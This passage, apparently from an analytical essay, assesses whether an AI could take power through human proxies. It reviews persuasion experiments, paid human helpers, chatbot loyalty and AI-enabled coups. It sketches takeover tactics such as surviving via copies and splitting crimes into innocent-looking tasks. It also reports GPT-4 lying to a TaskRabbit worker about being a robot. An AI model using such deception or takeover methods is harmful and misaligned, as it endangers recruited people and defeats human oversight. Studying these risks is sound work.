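The 1 and 5 per cent are invented. Real figures can't be worked out from a list of coups, because nobody knows how many outsiders have hoped to rule a country and got nowhere. The calculation also assumes that the bids are independent, and they probably aren't, since they would share a backer, a method and often a moment in history. Suppose each year has a 90 per cent chance of being so calm that every bid fails, and that in any other year each bid has a 10 per cent chance. A bid's average chance is still 1 per cent, but 100 bids in a single year now have only a 10 per cent chance of producing a winner,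 instead of 63 per cent. An AI that could make 100 bids every year for ten years would have about a 65 per cent chance of winning at least once, so being able to keep trying matters most when success depends on conditions that year.

The AI would also learn which approaches worked, and governments would learn what to look for, even from failures they never traced to an AI. A winning proxy might turn on his backer, and if half of them did, the 17 per cent would fall to about 8. But an AI with copies on computers all over the world might survive exposure.

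There might also be more than one such AI. If five of them each had an independent 17 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. But people who caught one AI trying this would look much harder for the other four.

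## How well AI systems persuade and recruit people

An AI would have to recruit one proxy before it could back a hundred. The argument from rulers assumes that an AI can produce words good enough to recruit people, and that people would respond to them as they did to Hitler's or Genghis Khan's. Researchers have recently tested both assumptions, mostly by paying people to chat with a program.

A ruler has to change people's opinions, get them to do particular things, keep their loyalty when obeying requires sacrifice, and make them cooperate with one another. In large experiments, AI systems have changed opinions and got people to do small things. Some users have become loyal to a chatbot, but nobody has shown that an AI can produce loyalty on purpose, and there is almost no evidence that an AI can organise its followers.

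### Against the debating champions

The best evidence on how well AI changes opinions comes from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or one of several AI models, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, so that the researchers could subtract any change that persuasion had not caused.

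The researchers gave the human persuaders a good chance of beating the AI. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them returned to practise against it, using a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The researchers also tested 19 professional canvassers and the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed in a persuasion tournament.

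| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best online workers from the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Debaters | 8.3 points |
| Debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

No individual debater or online worker had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the groups of people.

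The AI won mainly because it wrote faster. Its average reply was 294 words long and appeared in less than a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it performed the same as the debaters who had practised against it. Among both people and AI systems, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds. So the AI's advantage had little to do with the ability to read a crowd that people attribute to Hitler.

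*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports an earlier and larger experiment, also found AI conversations more persuasive than a single written message, by 41 to 52 per cent. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that tailoring the arguments to each person's attitudes and background added little there. This is surprising, since one would expect tailoring to be an AI's greatest advantage. Tailoring may still help when the listener has secrets, debts or ambitions, which matter less in an argument about housing policy.

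Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. In experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) got AI models to raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*). A later correction reversed the increase, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. An AI that wanted power would presumably not refuse, but its rivals could send out corrections.

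These experiments also bear on whether people discount an argument because a machine made it. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI talked to people about conspiracy theories they believed. Warning them that it would try to change their minds made no detectable difference to how far their belief fell, but removing its evidence and reasoning did. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people's opinions also moved after spoken conversations with an AI, even when nobody had told it to persuade them.

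Fodor thought an AI on a screen would struggle to inspire the conviction that rulers did. In text conversations, AI now changes opinions about public policy more than any kind of human persuader researchers have tested against it. But those persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, so none had the advantage of a friend, a commander or a neighbour from the choir. They might also have done better face to face, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that video makes political messages only slightly more persuasive.

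### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

In the 2025 experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to an older model remained after a month. In the later experiment, about 14 per cent remained after ten months. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60 per cent a month, only 0.01 per cent would have been left by then. The two experiments used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the change fades within weeks and a small part lasts.

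A ruler may not mind if the effect of persuasion fades. Hitler's campaign visits helped him most in a presidential campaign that lasted six days. A ruler who wants a crowd tonight needs people to stay convinced only until morning. Holding a country for ten years is harder because the AI would have to keep talking to people or make them depend on it in some other way.

### Getting people to listen

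Everyone in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation afterwards.

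Eight weeks of covert arguing moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with paid participants probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument.

A one-point shift could still decide a very close election if a chatbot argued for the same side with hundreds of millions of users. The covert chatbot also had to wait for its subject to come up. A bolder one could raise it, but people might notice and tell others. The result seriously weakens the idea that an AI could quietly change a population's views through everyday conversation. It matters less for an AI that needs a long conversation with one minister who has asked for its advice.

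Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for persuasive effects of AI outside experiments and found hardly any. One campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections reported that only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied to its text-message chatbot. Even if the chatbot had moved opinion by 21 points among those who replied, the average across everyone the campaign texted would have risen by less than 0.4 points. Some campaigns may not have been trying to persuade anybody, since CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that they used the technology to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to change their minds.

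Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-made advertising, but the polls still underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about conversation, since an advertisement is a one-way message and many other things can make polls wrong. His better example is the five foreign influence campaigns that OpenAI exposed in its first report on such campaigns. None reached a real audience, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

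Simon also thinks attention is the main obstacle. Unknown speakers have always struggled to get it, though Hitler's first audience was an exception because they could not leave the camp. An AI that people already consult about their work and marriages gets their attention more easily, but so far only on subjects they choose.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

These experiments partly test a prediction that the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity did, and that people could keep control of it. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for "persuading people to act against their own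 self-interest".

The half about forecasting now looks wrong. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (August 2026), Scott Alexander describes people who say they use modified versions of ordinary AI models to beat prediction markets and the stock market by wide margins, and he believes them.

The evidence on persuasion is limited because changing people's minds about a policy does not make them act, and most of the policies studied would require little of them. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to testing whether AI can persuade people to act at their own expense. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. An AI and 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years tried to persuade them to donate. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

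Giving money away goes against narrow self-interest, and the AI beat trained human canvassers by a factor of three at getting people to do it. But most people who give 21 pence to a children's charity don't think they have harmed themselves. The canvassers also worked alone, and the software stopped them from pasting in prepared text, so they lacked the team and tools that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Nobody has tested whether an AI can get people to risk their jobs or lives, and no ethics committee would let a researcher try.

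Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion, this would protect people from an AI less than one might think. Rulers mostly made it in their followers' interest to obey. An AI with stolen money could do something similar without persuading anybody to act against their interests.

### Getting a single act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by Hackenburg and others, reports sizeable effects on people's opinions and on their actions, including signing petitions and giving money. Changes in attitude were a poor guide to changes in behaviour, and the dense factual arguments that worked best on opinions worked less well on actions. The effect on donations did not last. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI did not give detectably more than the others.

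Paying people to help is simpler than persuading them. In a safety test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with an online puzzle meant to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and was operating the browser, so the model had much more help than retellings usually mention.

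AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, have since paid people more directly. In 2025 the company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. People from the firm Andon Labs restocked the shelves at Claude's request for an hourly fee. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold things for less than they had cost. A website called RentAHuman opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could book people for errands. When a reporter from *Wired* offered his services there, the agents mostly asked him to promote AI start-ups, on behalf of people with something to sell.

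These jobs were harmless, and the workers had no reason to refuse them. A case without AI is a better guide to what strangers will do for pay. In March 2024 a fire destroyed goods bound for Ukraine in a London warehouse. Dylan Earl, who was about 20, had arranged it with contacts from the Russian mercenary group Wagner over the messaging app Telegram. He and an accomplice recruited the men who lit the fire. A program could have written the messages to Earl, but his contacts also had the reputation of a feared organisation backed by a state. The police caught Earl within weeks, and a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

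An AI would have the same trouble keeping helpers as Wagner did. Each crime would lose it a few helpers, and each arrest would give the police another phone to search. It could reduce the risk by splitting a job into parts that look innocent, so that one person rents a van, another collects a parcel, and neither knows why. Employers often divide work this way for legitimate reasons, and most people never ask what their part is for.

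### Loyalty to a chatbot

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many users found warmer. Some described losing a friend, and users' complaints led OpenAI to restore the model to paying customers within days. According to O'Reilly, the technology publisher, Narayanan called changes of personality "a whole new switching cost", meaning something customers lose when they change products. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite renewed protests.

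People do get attached to particular models and will go to some trouble to keep them. But nearly all of these users were defending something they enjoyed, and they gave up little beyond their time and a subscription. They also failed to save GPT-4o, which OpenAI switched off even though it had more devoted users than most political parties have members.

A smaller number of people have acted on behalf of a persona, a character that a chatbot takes on over many conversations. Adele Lopez collected such cases in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on LessWrong. From the spring of 2025, many users, mostly of GPT-4o, came to believe that their chatbot had awakened to some spiritual truth. They posted its manifestos, set up forums and campaigned for AI rights. Some published prompts that would bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. This comes closer to recruitment than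 anything in the experiments, because the persona had encouraged users to spread it. Lopez worked from public posts, though, so nobody knows how many people this happened to or how many soon lost interest.

The most alarming report comes from a lawsuit that a Florida man's father filed in March 2026. It alleges that the man came to believe Google's chatbot Gemini was his wife, and that the chatbot sent him, armed with knives, to a place near Miami airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. No truck came, and he later killed himself. Google said that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times.

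If the allegation is true, a chatbot that could only produce words got a man to risk prison for it. But there is no sign that the chatbot had a larger plan that involved the truck. The man was also too ill to make a good lieutenant. Bo'orchu and Molotov were useful because they could act sensibly on their own for months, and an AI would need helpers like them.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that strong conviction is harder to produce than doubt. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether an AI could strengthen or weaken the views people already held. The AI made people less confident in their views, and the effect lasted up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that it could make them more confident. This ability would be more useful for detaching officers from a government than for getting them to die for the AI.

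The number of users might partly make up for this. If 500 million people talk to chatbots and one in 100,000 becomes devoted enough to take real risks, which is a guess, that makes 5,000 people, roughly as many as the storm troopers Hitler had in the spring of 1923. But the chatbot's followers would live all over the world and mostly not know that the others existed, whereas Hitler's men lived near each other, drilled together and knew their officers.

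### Followers who cooperate with one another

In the persuasion experiments, each person talked to the AI alone, and nobody's choice depended on what another participant did. The experiments therefore don't show whether an AI could make each officer believe that the others have already joined a coup, as Singh's plotters try to do.

There is little evidence on how well AI systems recruit people. In 2025 the AI Village, a project in which several AI agents pursue a common goal while the public watches online, told its agents to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. They planned and publicised an event in a San Francisco park, and about two dozen people came. A human volunteer had to host it, and many of the guests surely came because AI agents had organised it, a novelty that will wear off.

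GPT-4o's defenders wrote petitions and coordinated their protests under a shared slogan, and believers in spiritual personas found each other on forums. In both cases, people organised themselves around a chatbot, much as QAnon's followers did around Q's posts, and there is no good evidence that the chatbot directed them. A chatbot in this position is a figurehead, which can be powerful but usually doesn't decide what the movement does.

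An AI might well learn to lead such a group. It could introduce users to each other, settle their quarrels and remind them of meetings, which is most of the work of running a local party branch. An AI that did this for a few thousand people would be much more worrying than one that excelled at debate.

### When the followers are software

Ord imagined an AI using computers mainly to get money and leverage over the people who would do its physical work. He was right that AI systems would not need robots to start affecting the world, but they now do so through software as well as by talking to people. Agents write and run programs, send email and operate other people's computer systems, and Simon remarks that the latest models are getting good at hacking. An AI that can give a computer valid commands doesn't need to persuade anyone to carry them out.

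In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, researchers at the institute Forethought, argue that every ruler so far could have fallen if enough soldiers, officials and workers had refused to cooperate. If AI systems did the work of these people, one person or a small group could seize power without winning them over.

They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model, and that loyalty would spread into the government and the army as they bought the model. Or a few people could keep exclusive use of an AI far better than anyone else's at planning, weapons design or hacking.

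A chain of command made up of software could carry out orders more reliably than one made up of people. If nine people in ten obey at each of seven tiers, 48 per cent of the bottom tier acts on an order. If the people are replaced by programs that each obey with probability 0.999, more than 99 per cent does. But copies of one model are likely to make the same choice. If human soldiers each obey with probability 0.9, independently of one another, a commander can count on about nine-tenths of them. If the soldiers were copies that decided alike, there would be a 90 per cent chance that all obeyed and a 10 per cent chance that none did.

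A plotter could find out beforehand whether an AI model would help. An officer planning a coup has to sound out his colleagues, any of whom may report him, whereas someone with a private copy of a model can ask it a thousand times how it would respond and then retrain it. Developers can also train a model to refuse to help with coups, as Davidson and his co-authors recommend, and every copy will then have that training. The conspiracy experiments show in a small way that this can work, because GPT-5.2 refused a request that other models accepted.

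Software would also make Stalin's method of filling offices with his own people much faster. When a company updates a model, it changes every copy its customers use, often within a day. A government that had handed its paperwork to that model might not notice the change.

If an AI can work through copies of itself, the comparison with historical rulers is weaker for both sides of the dispute. It would matter less that the AI cannot stand beside its soldiers or make them love it, but the success of Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan would also be weak evidence about its chances, because they succeeded by winning people over. Their careers are most relevant to the period in which people still hold the rifles, drive the fuel trucks and can cut off the power. Armies and factories are automating at different speeds, and a plotter would need people wherever machines were missing.

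The comparison also becomes less favourable to an AI acting alone, because the people who own the machines could use them first. Davidson and his co-authors worry mainly about such people. One reader argued in a comment on their essay that a human coup would make it easier for the AI to take power itself. Someone who uses AI systems to seize a country has to trust them and cannot easily have other people watch them. He would rely on the AI much as Toghrul relied on Temüjin, and he would already have dismissed the officers who might have defended him.
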